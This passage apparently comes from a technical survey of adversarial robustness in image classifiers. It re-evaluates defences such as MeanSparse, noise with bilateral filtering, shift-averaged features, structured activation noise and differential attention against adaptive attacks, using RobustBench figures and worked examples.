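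RobustBench lists results for an attack that uses both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD with BPDA. The attack lowered MeanSparse's best CIFAR-10 result from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same network reaches without MeanSparse. On the RaWideResNet, it lowered accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the plain network. RobustBench reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

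The list of downloadable models on Ecosyste.ms allows three more comparisons. It gives one robust accuracy per network and does not name the attack, but its figures for the three CIFAR networks above are the BPDA results. With the three new pairs, the comparison is:

| Test | Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
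| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 84.33% | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 42.25% | −0.41 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.56% | 58.92% | −0.64 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 58.22% | −0.26 |

MeanSparse has the lower robust accuracy in all six comparisons. Most of the differences are small, and the last is only 13 of the 5,000 images in the ImageNet test. The comparisons also share test images, so they are not independent, and together they are weak evidence that MeanSparse does harm. But none of the claimed gain of 1.6 to 2.6 points remains.

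A stronger attack might lower the figures in either column. The figures for the plain networks are probably more accurate, because those networks have no flat regions of this kind to mislead a standard attack. The plain CIFAR-100 network was also tested with a further attack, MALT, which lowered its accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%, or one image out of 10,000.

MeanSparse did much less harm than k-winners-take-all, which was used during adversarial training and made it less effective. MeanSparse is added after training and lets most activations through, so the network keeps nearly all the robustness it had already learned.

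RobustBench shows another addition to a robust network whose apparent gain, like MeanSparse's, became a loss once the attack bypassed the added part. A 2021 defence added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The combined network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% when testers also tried perturbations made for the original network.

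MeanSparse also tests the rules meant to make standard attacks reliable. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, the benchmark admits only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and do not solve an optimisation problem during classification. MeanSparse can meet all three conditions, since its gradient is zero only inside the band. AutoAttack still overestimated its robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points, which is more than the gain being measured.

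### Networks without adversarial training

The designers describe MeanSparse as a step to apply after adversarial training. All its entries in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings build on adversarially trained networks, so the rankings don't measure its effect without adversarial training. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

MeanSparse is unlikely to protect such a network, because it can absorb a disturbance only if the disturbance is smaller than the band. In the example based on Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the attack shifted inactive neurons by 0.001 in a purified network and by 0.1 in an ordinary one. A band of 0.05 on either side of the mean would absorb the first shift but not the second. Widening the band to 0.1 would absorb both, but it would also erase the response of a neuron whose own pattern was present, since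 that pattern had a strength of only 0.1. Adversarial training therefore has to shrink the disturbance first, and the re-evaluation suggests that MeanSparse then adds little.

### Standing among the most robust classifiers

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the plain WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71%, and its MeanSparse version second. The RaWideResNet was fourth and its MeanSparse version seventh. On CIFAR-100, a plain network was also first and its MeanSparse version second. MeanSparse's high positions therefore come from the networks it was applied to.

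The CIFAR-10 ranking contained no defence published after 2024, so its record is the best submitted result and may not include newer work. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method scores 44.04%, almost 30 points below the leader. The leader was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A smaller network from the same study, trained with the same number of synthetic images, reached 71.59%. Enlarging the network therefore added 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points that MeanSparse had seemed to add.

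The effect of training is even clearer in small networks. A3 brought a ResNet-18 to 47.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 that reaches 52.48% with a different way of varying the training images, and a close variant of that network that reaches 58.50% after training with 100 million synthetic images.

For ImageNet, the list on Ecosyste.ms ranks a Swin-L first (59.68%), another Swin-L second (59.56%) and the MeanSparse version of that second network third (58.92%). Ecosyste.ms dates the last update of the project's code to March 2025. The list covers only models that anyone can download, and more robust ones exist. Wang (2024) reports in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that larger networks and more training data raised the best ℓ∞ result on ImageNet by 11.4 points. If the earlier record was the second Swin-L's 59.56%, the new one was about 71%. The same approach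 raised the best results by 14.2 points for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1, although the network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Even before the re-evaluation, MeanSparse's ImageNet gain was less than a quarter of the ℓ∞ gain from scale.

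## Adding noise, filtering and averaging

MeanSparse alters the activations from a single pass over the image. Other defences make small, often random changes to the image or its activations, and many combine the results of several passes. These changes should preserve the evidence for the class, since a panda moved one pixel to the left is still a panda, but they may disrupt a perturbation tuned to one exact input. If they do, averaging would raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

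### What averaging removes

Suppose a classifier processes n altered copies of an image. Each copy gives evidence of 1 for the correct class, plus a random disturbance with standard deviation s. If the disturbances are independent, their variances add, so their sum has a standard deviation of s√n and their average has a standard deviation of s/√n. With s = 2, a single copy gives the right class 69% of the time. Averaging 25 copies cuts the standard deviation to 0.4 and raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.5 to 2.5, which gives the right class 99.4% of the time.

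An attacker can choose a perturbation whose effects on the copies are not independent. Take 25 copies whose gradients are at right angles to one another, and an ℓ2 budget large enough to lower the evidence in any one copy by 6:

| Disturbance | Effect in each copy | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Random and independent | typically 2 | typically 0.4 |
| Tuned to one copy | 6 in that copy, 0 in the rest | 0.24 |
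| Tuned to the average | 1.2 in every copy | 1.2 |

Only the last perturbation reliably outweighs the evidence of 1. The average of 25 networks is itself a network, and its gradient is the average of the 25 gradients. PGD can therefore attack it like any other network.

Averaging does help in this example, because it reduces the informed attacker's best effect from 6 to 1.2. But a test that used the perturbation tuned to one copy would put the disturbance at a fifth of its true size. The real benefit also depends on how much the gradients disagree. If every pair has correlation r, averaging multiplies the attacker's best effect by

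√( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

which equals 1/√n when r = 0 and 1 when the gradients are identical. With r = 0.36, the factor never falls below 0.6, however many copies the defence uses.

If the defender instead adds random noise to the pixels, a linear classifier's output w·(x + δ + noise) averages to w·x + w·δ. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the attacker's perturbation δ unchanged. Any gain in robustness must come from the curved boundaries of a deep network or from what the network learns by training on noisy images.

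Noise can also make a defence look stronger by obscuring the gradient. An attacker can reduce this noise by averaging n measurements of the gradient, which divides the noise's standard deviation by √n. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 3. One measurement gives the right direction 63% of the time, the average of two 68%, and the average of twenty 93%.

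### Earlier random networks

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier methods that combine several noisy passes through a network. Random self-ensemble (2017) adds noise to the pixels and to intermediate layers. Randomized smoothing (2019) adds noise to the pixels and can certify that no attack below a certain strength will succeed.

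Dapello and colleagues studied networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex of monkeys, including the random variation in its responses. Their attack on newly built random networks averaged several noisy gradients at each step. To find out why the noise helped, they recorded activations from many noisy passes over a clean image and over slightly perturbed versions of it, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. For small perturbations, the groups overlapped too much for the classifier to separate them.

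More noise hid larger perturbations, but it also made different classes overlap. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, and robustness was highest at an intermediate noise level. When Dapello and colleagues trained a speech-recognition network with noise and switched the noise off for the attack, the network kept some of its robustness, so gradient masking by the noise can't explain the whole gain.

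Defences that clean the image have a poorer record. *Adversarial purification with the manifold hypothesis* (2024) lists several that used a generative model or an autoencoder to remove the perturbation but were vulnerable to BPDA, the attack later used on MeanSparse, which computes gradients using a smooth substitute for part of the defence. Cleaning with diffusion models withstood BPDA, but its robustness dropped significantly when attackers used a gradient better suited to those models.

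### Gaussian noise and a bilateral filter

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then apply a bilateral filter 10 to 100 times, in both training and testing. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 46 pixel steps, which is nearly six times the usual attack budget of 8.

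The bilateral filter, which Xie and colleagues had tried on features, averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives less weight to those that are far away or differ in brightness. For example, if a pixel of brightness 0.50 has neighbours of 0.52 and 0.90, the neighbours get weights of 0.98 and 0.0003 at the setting used for the first pass, ignoring distance. The result is 0.51, compared with 0.64 for a plain average, so the filter smooths small variations and keeps edges sharp.

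The theory behind the combination concerns the shape of the region around an image in which the network errs and a person would not. Stalder and colleagues fix the volume of this region and ask which shape would defeat each defence:

- An ideal filter pulls every altered image back towards the original. It defeats perturbations near the edge of the budget, but a thin filament of errors that reaches close to the original image gets past it.
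- Noise moves the perturbed image in a random direction. It usually knocks the image out of a thin filament, but not out of a thick ball of errors.

An attack can defeat both defenses only if the region of errors is thick and close to the image, which takes more volume than either property alone. Adversarial training could add to the effect by shrinking that volume.

The argument shows why the two operations might complement each other, but it does not prove that their joint gain must exceed the sum of their separate gains. It also assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that no real filter does this. The theory does not settle which operation should come first.

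### Is the joint gain larger than the sum?

Stalder and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network (EfficientNet-B0) and a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The PGD column below shows results for ten steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. The last column shows results for 50 steps of ordinary PGD, averaging two noisy gradients at each step.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD with averaging |
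|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

When noise was added first, the joint gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains under four of the study's five attacks. Under FGSM, the joint gain was 30.4 percentage points and the separate gains summed to 25.8. Under PGD with averaging, the corresponding figures were 18.7 and 12.8.

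Percentage points are misleading in this comparison because accuracy does not rise in proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. In the two-class model, robust accuracy is Φ of a ratio, and when accuracy is near zero, raising the ratio adds very few points. The FGSM accuracies convert to ratios of −1.81 with no defence, −1.28 with the filter and −0.75 with noise. Adding both improvements to the undefended ratio gives −0.21, or about 41% accuracy. The filter and noise together reached only 33.9%, so on this scale the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The conversion is rough for a deep network, but with it the combination's extra percentage points can be explained without any special interaction between noise and filter.

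The effect also disappeared on Imagenet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At 4/255, accuracy under PGD with averaging was 11.5% with no defence, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter. Stalder and colleagues suggest that noise alone may have brought most of the available gain.

The choice of attack affected accuracy more than the order of the operations did. On CIFAR-10, PGD with averaging and more steps left the noisy networks with about half the accuracy they had under the shorter PGD attack, while the adversarially trained network lost only 8 points. With 50 filter passes at test time instead of 10, the combined defence reached 47.3% accuracy under the shorter attack, almost level with adversarial training, but only 30.8% under the attack with averaging.

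### Results with adversarial training

Stalder and colleagues then added the preprocessing to wide residual networks trained with TRADES and synthetic images. They tested these networks with standard AutoAttack and with a version that averages gradients over the noise:

| Network | No preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, averaged AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
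| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10, short training | 61.60% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WideResNet-28-10, long training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Stalder and colleagues' network has a best score of 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the plain WideResNet-94-16 and 75.28% for the WideResNet with MeanSparse. They claim a lead of 0.6 points over the plain network. However, standard AutoAttack does not average over the noise, so the averaged score of 73.00% is the better estimate, and it is 0.7 points below the plain network's score.

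The preprocessing still improved every network in the table, by 1.6 to 6.5 points after averaging, but the comparisons are not exact. The plain WideResNet-82-12 came from an earlier study and trained on three times as many synthetic images, which gave it an advantage over the preprocessed version. In the first three rows, the gains look larger because the plain networks, which Stalder and colleagues trained themselves, scored slightly below the published figures for the same recipe, for reasons they could not identify.

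The saving in computation is better supported. The WideResNet-82-12 with preprocessing is about half the size of the plain WideResNet-94-16 and took about 35% as much arithmetic to train. Ten filter passes add less than 0.01% to the arithmetic this network needs to classify an image. According to the fit Stalder and colleagues made to earlier networks, accepting 0.7 points less accuracy would reduce training computation by only about 15%, so most of the saving remains after the averaged attack. Their fits also show that the advantage narrows as the amount of training increases. Stalder and colleagues suggest that large networks may learn to do something like the preprocessing themselves.

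They suspected some gradient masking, especially at larger budgets, and designed an attack called TABPDA to avoid it. TABPDA computes gradients through the filter but leaves out the noise, on the grounds that it averages to zero. Under this attack, the preprocessing still added at least 5.5 points to the two smaller networks at the standard budget.

That evidence is weaker than it seems. Leaving out the noise would give the true average only if the filter were linear, and a bilateral filter is not, because its weights depend on the pixel values. Noise of this strength makes two equally bright neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.25, enough to cut the weight between them from 1 to about 0.04. TABPDA therefore follows the gradient of a noticeably different system. It also took at most ten steps, and averaged AutoAttack left some of the same networks with smaller gains. A further test could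 average many gradients over the noise while treating the filter as if it left the pixels unchanged, as in the attack that removed MeanSparse's gain.

### Shifting the image and averaging its features

The second defence, from *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* by Lao, Zhang and colleagues, needs no training or random numbers. It is named after stochastic resonance, a technique for measuring signals finer than an instrument's resolution. An instrument that rounds down to whole numbers always reads 0.3 as 0. Adding offsets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 before rounding gives seven readings of 0 and three of 1, which average 0.3.

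A network's feature maps usually have a coarser grid than the image, so moving the image by one pixel changes how a perturbation falls on that grid. The defence works in four steps:

1. Shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction. This gives (2d + 1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3.
2. Run each copy through the network up to a chosen layer.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image if necessary, and shift it back so that all the maps line up.
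4. Average the maps, return the result to its original resolution and run the remaining layers once.

In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Perez, Alfarra and colleagues averaged a network's predictions, rather than its features, over several transformed copies of the image.

Lao and colleagues argue that averaging N copies shrinks the disturbance by a factor of about √N if its effects on the aligned features are nearly uncorrelated. They measured those correlations in a small vision transformer on ImageNet, under an attack using 100 steps of PGD that differentiated through every shift. The average correlation was 0.09 after the first operation and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the later blocks.

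These correlations are low enough for averaging to help, but too high for the √N rule to hold. With 49 copies and a correlation of 0.36, the formula above gives an averaged disturbance 61% of its original size, whereas the √N rule gives 14%. The 61% figure is only an estimate, because the formula also assumes that the disturbance is the same size in every copy.

Averaging 81 shifted copies also reportedly cut the distance between the clean and attacked features of another network, DINO, from 12.30 to 2.12. This distance measures only the noise. Averaging could also bring the features of different classes closer together, and the signal-to-noise ratio would then rise by less. Clean accuracy rose slightly on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which suggests that much of the signal survives.

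A comparison of rotations and shifts supports the idea that the copies have to share the same signal. In a ResNet-50, the realigned features of rotated images matched the original features less closely than those of shifted images did. At 8/255 and d = 3, accuracy under PGD was 15.15% with rotations and 21.17% with shifts. However, rotations did slightly better with the smallest set of changes.

### Attacks through every shift

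Lao and colleagues' most informative test used a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The "Combined" figure counts only images that the network classified correctly under all four attacks (FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W).

| Attack | No averaging | Averaging, attack not adapted | Averaging, attack through every shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 48.22% | 56.08% | 53.58% |
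| PGD-100 | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| C&W | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Combined | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

Because the shifts are fixed, an attacker can compute the exact gradient of the average without sampling. Using this gradient reduced the apparent gain under PGD-100 from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The method therefore appears to add some real robustness to an adversarially trained network.

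The remaining gain is probably smaller than 6 points. AutoAttack without adaptation reduced accuracy to 49.78%, lower than the 50.95% left by all four adapted attacks together, so the adapted attacks still failed to find some perturbations that fool the network. The natural next test would be to run AutoAttack through every shift. AutoAttack leaves accuracy 1.8 points below the four attacks' combined figure on the plain network, and 3.9 points below it on the defended network without adaptation. A similar drop from 50.95% would leave between 47% and 49%, still above the plain network's 44.11%.

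Lao and colleagues describe the extra time and memory that adapted attacks need as an advantage of the defence. With PGD-100, an adapted attack took eight times as long, and its memory use for one ImageNet-sized picture rose from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes. But some ordinary graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker could use less by processing the copies one at a time and adding up their gradients. The extra computation slows evaluation but doesn't make the network harder to fool.

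The results without adversarial training are much less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the accuracy of an MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at 8/255. The paper gives no matching figure for an attack through every shift. Judging by the one-copy row of the first table, a jump of that size would be expected if the attacker tuned the perturbation to the unshifted image.

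In the ImageNet tests on a ResNet-50, the attack was weak even against the undefended network, which kept 15.21% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 8.51% at 8/255. Strong attacks leave ordinary networks at or near zero. "Ensemble everything everywhere", which also combines predictions from altered copies, lost most of its apparent robustness once the attack took its averaging and noise into account. Averaging over shifts may lose as much on networks without adversarial training.

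### Noise shaped like an attack

The third defence chooses the directions of its noise. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, estimate these directions from the network's own response to altered images:

1. Train a network as usual. Run clean images and altered versions of them through it, and record how each activation in one layer changes.
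2. Compute the covariance matrix C of these changes, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
3. Rescale C so that the average variance per activation has a chosen value.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer. Train the later layers again on clean images, adding random Gaussian noise with covariance C to the activations.
5. Keep adding the noise at test time.

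Suppose an attack moves two activations up or down together, while the classes differ in which of the two is larger. Noise with the attack's covariance also moves the two together, so it leaves their difference unchanged. Independent noise of the same strength changes the difference and makes the classes harder to tell apart.

This method raises the ratio through training more than through averaging. For a linear classifier trained on squared error, the average error under the noise is exactly

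(y − w·x)² + wᵀCw

The second term is the variance that the noise adds to the score. Training can reduce it by giving less weight to directions in which the attack moves the activations. If those directions also separate the classes, reducing their weight also loses some signal. In the experiments, networks with noise modelled on attacks had a noticeably higher training error than those with independent noise. This suggests that attacks move the activations along directions that help separate the classes.

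Preble and colleagues worked mainly with a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared the full covariance with a version that keeps each activation's variance but drops the correlations, and with noise of equal strength in every activation. These are the results at a budget of 0.16, about 41 pixel steps, with noise in the second layer:

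| Attack | Full covariance | Variances only | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoAttack's PGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

All three kinds of noise had the same total strength, so the correlations made a large difference in this layer. They didn't in the first layer, where accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD at a budget of 0.10 was 49% with the full covariance and 56% with the variances alone.

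Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over the noise, so all of these figures may be too high. Stronger noise raised accuracy under medium and strong gradient attacks but not under the gradient-free Square Attack or on naturally distorted images. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible. Testing with an attack that averages many gradients could distinguish between these explanations. It might also change the ranking of the three kinds of noise if some obscure the gradient more than others.

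The gains transferred well between attacks. Covariances estimated from FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack's PGD gave nearly the same robustness against every attack tested. A covariance estimated from Square Attack worked about as well at small budgets but less well against strong gradient attacks.

Random pixel noise also worked well for estimating the covariance. At a budget of 0.18, accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD was 33% with a covariance estimated from images with Gaussian noise and 25% with one estimated from the attack itself. At 0.04, the attack-based covariance did better, with 72% accuracy compared with 69%. Pixel noise probably works because it shows which directions the early layers amplify most. If J is the matrix that turns small pixel changes into activation changes, pixel noise of variance v produces activation noise with covariance vJJᵀ. An attacker with a limited budget benefits from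 the same directions.

The benefits of noise modelled on natural distortions mostly transferred poorly to adversarial attacks. Noise modelled on motion blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 30% to 64%, but noise modelled on blur or rotation gave little or no protection against attacks.

Adversarial training did better than any version of the method. Against PGD at a budget of 0.10, accuracy was 74% with adversarial training and 57% with full-covariance noise in the second layer. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the input images also generally protected better than the method at low and medium budgets. Combining it with the structured noise worked better than either alone, particularly against strong attacks.

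## Differential attention: noise cancellation that can increase vulnerability

When noise shifts two activations by the same amount, as Preble and colleagues' structured noise does, the difference between them stays the same. Differential attention builds this kind of subtraction into the network. It computes two versions of the same quantity and subtracts one from the other, which cancels what they share. This raises a signal-to-noise ratio on ordinary inputs, but image models that use differential attention have often been easier to fool than models that don't.

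### Subtracting one attention map from another

Attention is the averaging step in a transformer. Xie and colleagues also used it in one version of their denoising blocks. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a list of numbers, called a token. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The token's new representation is the weighted average of all the values. The table of weights for all the tokens is called the attention map.

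A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens always get some attention. *Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced a remedy for language models. Each attention unit, or head, computes two maps with separate queries and keys, and its output is

(A₁ − λA₂)V

where A₁ and A₂ are the maps, V holds the values and λ is a number that the network learns. The paper compares this to noise-cancelling headphones and to differential amplifiers, which remove interference that reaches both of their inputs.

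Suppose a picture of a dog has three tokens, and λ = 0.8:

| Token | A₁ | A₂ | 0.8 × A₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0 |

In A₁ alone, the background gets 60% of the attention. After the subtraction, only the dog's head has any weight. Its weight falls from 0.40 to 0.20, but the original design then rescales each attention head's output to a standard size, so the relative weights matter more than their total.

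### Benefits on ordinary inputs

*Differential Transformer* reports that a language model with differential attention needs about 65% of the parameters or training text of a standard transformer to match its performance. When the models had to find two of six facts hidden in a long text, the standard model was 55% accurate and the differential model 85%. When the answer was at the end of the text, the differential model gave it more attention (0.40 instead of 0.09) and gave irrelevant text less (0.01 instead of 0.49), which raised the ratio of relevant to irrelevant attention from about 0.2 to about 40.

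*DiffCLIP* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) applied the method to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits best. With differential attention in every layer, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.8% to 33.8%. It also gained an average of 2.1 percentage points on four harder variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusual photographs. But a simple classifier trained on the model's features lost 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. None of these tests used perturbations designed to fool the model.

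Cancellation explains only part of the benefit. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a language model with differential attention and compared its pairs of maps. The two maps agreed closely on unimportant tokens and much less on the 5% that received the most attention, as the noise-cancelling account predicts. But subtracting one map from the other often left fewer near-zero weights than ordinary attention has. Many tokens received negative weights, which let the model count them as evidence against something instead of ignoring them.

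### How an attack can use the subtraction

Now let an attacker perturb the dog picture so that 0.02 of the weight in A₁ moves from the head to the grass. With ordinary attention, the head's weight would fall from 0.40 to 0.38, a loss of 5%. With differential attention, the loss depends on what the same perturbation does to A₂:

| Effect on the head's weight in A₂ | Head's weight after subtraction | Loss |
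|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.02, as in A₁ | 0.196 | 2% |
| Stays the same | 0.180 | 10% |
| Rises by 0.02 | 0.164 | 18% |

The subtraction protects the head's weight only if the perturbation moves both maps in the same direction. If the perturbation moves only A₁, the relative loss doubles, because the subtraction halves the weight without reducing the disturbance. If the maps move in opposite directions, the disturbances add.

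Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a formula. Let g₁ be the size of the gradient of A₁, which measures how strongly the map responds to a small change in the input. Let ρ be the size of A₂'s gradient divided by g₁, and θ the angle between the two gradients. The gradient of the difference then has size

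g₁ × √(1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos θ)

With λ = 0.8 and equally sensitive maps (ρ = 1), the square root is 0.2 when the gradients point the same way and 1.8 when they point in opposite directions. These are the factors in the table, where a shift of 0.02 became 0.004 or 0.036. Subtraction increases sensitivity whenever cos θ is below λρ/2, which is 0.4 here, so the gradients don't have to point in opposite directions. When they are at right angles, for example, the factor is 1.28.

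Takahashi and colleagues argue that training teaches the network to move the two attention maps in opposite directions at relevant tokens, because A₁ has to be high where A₂ is low for a token to stand out. Kong and colleagues' finding that the maps agree least on the most important tokens is consistent with this, although it concerns the attention weights and not their gradients.

In this example, a disturbance that affects both maps equally shrinks to a fifth of its size, but an attacker can look for one that affects them oppositely, which has nine times the effect. The signal-to-noise argument tends to merge resistance to these two kinds of disturbance. A ratio that counted only the shared kind would be high but a poor measure of robustness, much like the ordinary ratio in the two-class model when the attacker exploited the weak features.

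The formula compares the sensitivity of the difference with that of A₁, which may not behave like the map in a standard transformer. If A₁ were half as sensitive as a standard map, the difference would be only 0.9 times as sensitive as that map, even with complete opposition. The formula therefore does not prove that differential attention is always more sensitive than standard attention. Comparing the two designs requires measurements on trained networks.

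### The Lipschitz bound and its estimate

Takahashi and colleagues also derive a bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For an image x, this is the largest value that

‖A(x + ξ) − A(x)‖ / ‖ξ‖

can take for any perturbation ξ. A value of 3 means that some perturbation changes the attention map by three times its own size. The constant describes sensitivity near one image, while the Lipschitz constant in the margin condition covers all images. It also concerns the attention map, not the class scores.

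Their bound states that the constant for differential attention, divided by the constant for standard attention, is at most

γ × √(1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos θ)

where γ is the sensitivity of A₁ relative to a standard map. The published proof does not establish this. It argues that each constant is at most the size of the corresponding gradient, then divides one ceiling by the other. If the ceilings are 1.8 and 1, the constants could still be 1.5 and 0.5, and their ratio would be 3. Even a valid upper bound would show only how much more sensitive differential attention could be, not that it is. The gradient formula does not depend on this step and remains correct.

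Takahashi and colleagues estimated the constant in trained networks by applying random perturbations of up to 8/255 and measuring how much the attention maps changed. The estimates were much higher with differential attention, particularly in layers with a large λ. Random perturbations rarely include the worst one, so the true constants may be far larger. The result still shows that differential attention can respond more strongly to random pixel noise, even though it is designed to cancel a different kind of noise, attention to irrelevant tokens.

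They also compared the gradients of the two maps directly. In the single-layer networks, the gradients pointed in opposing directions (cos θ < 0) for most perturbations. In DiffCLIP, opposing gradients were most common in the first layer but also occurred in later ones.

### Attacks on image models

For the main comparison, Takahashi and colleagues trained small vision transformers (ViT) and versions with differential attention (DiffViT) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These networks had a single attention layer, except in tests of depth. The researchers also attacked pretrained CLIP and DiffCLIP models on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. None of the networks in these comparisons had adversarial training, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the subtraction.

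The attacks included PGD, AutoAttack and C&W. Another used PGD to fill a small square of the image with unrestricted pixel values. The metric was the attack success rate, the share of attempts that change the network's prediction, so a lower rate is better.

The single-layer DiffViT had a higher attack success rate than the ViT in every comparison on both CIFAR datasets. DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than CLIP on COCO at every perturbation budget and patch size. On ImageNet, DiffCLIP was slightly more vulnerable to ordinary perturbations, but the two models were nearly equal under patch attacks. Repeating PGD from three random starting points raised the success rates but did not change the ranking.

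These single-layer networks may exaggerate the problem. Their λ started at 0.8, while in the original language models the starting value rose from 0.2 in the first layer toward 0.8 in deeper ones. If the two attention maps are equally sensitive and completely opposed, a λ of 0.2 multiplies sensitivity by 1.2, while a λ of 0.8 multiplies it by 1.8. But DiffCLIP also starts at 0.8 in every layer, so the setting is realistic for image models.

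### Deeper networks

Differential attention was more robust than standard attention in some deeper networks. Takahashi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. With perturbations of up to 1/255, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded most often against the one-layer DiffViT and less often as the number of layers increased, until DiffViT was more robust than ViT. The advantage disappeared at 4/255, where the attacks fooled both kinds of network most of the time. C&W, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, also needed larger changes to fool DiffViT on every image when it had more layers.

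They attribute this to each layer cancelling part of the disturbance left by the one before. If a layer can enlarge a disturbance by a factor L and cancellation multiplies it by α, the bound after D layers is (αL)^D. The bound for standard attention has the same form but without α. They conclude that the two bounds cross at some depth, and that differential attention is more fragile than standard attention in networks shallower than this and more robust in deeper ones.

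The bounds cannot cross in this way if the factors are constant. Suppose a standard layer has a factor of 1. If L is 1.5 and α is 0.6, each differential layer has a factor of 0.9, so differential attention has the lower bound at every depth. If α is 0.8, the factor is 1.2 and the bound is higher at every depth. A crossover requires the factors to change as the network gets deeper, and the experiments did not measure α. Multiplying by α may also count the same cancellation twice, because the Lipschitz constant of a differential layer already includes the effect of the subtraction.

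The Lipschitz estimates do not explain the trend either, because the average estimate per layer rose with depth in DiffViT while the attack success rate at 1/255 fell.

Nor did the pattern recur in a test on Tiny ImageNet, which used four-layer networks:

| PGD attack | ViT | DiffViT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 18.66% | 23.64% |
| 1/255 | 23.09% | 28.22% |
| 2/255 | 38.57% | 38.66% |
| 4/255 | 64.90% | 63.18% |
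| Patch of 2 × 2 pixels | 14.98% | 18.34% |
| Patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 61.39% | 64.65% |

DiffViT was clearly worse at the smallest perturbation budgets and slightly better only at 4/255. If depth mainly protects against small perturbations, the advantage should have appeared at the smallest budgets. Four layers may be too few for this harder dataset, but so far the evidence that depth helps comes from small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

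### Subtracting less, and training against attacks

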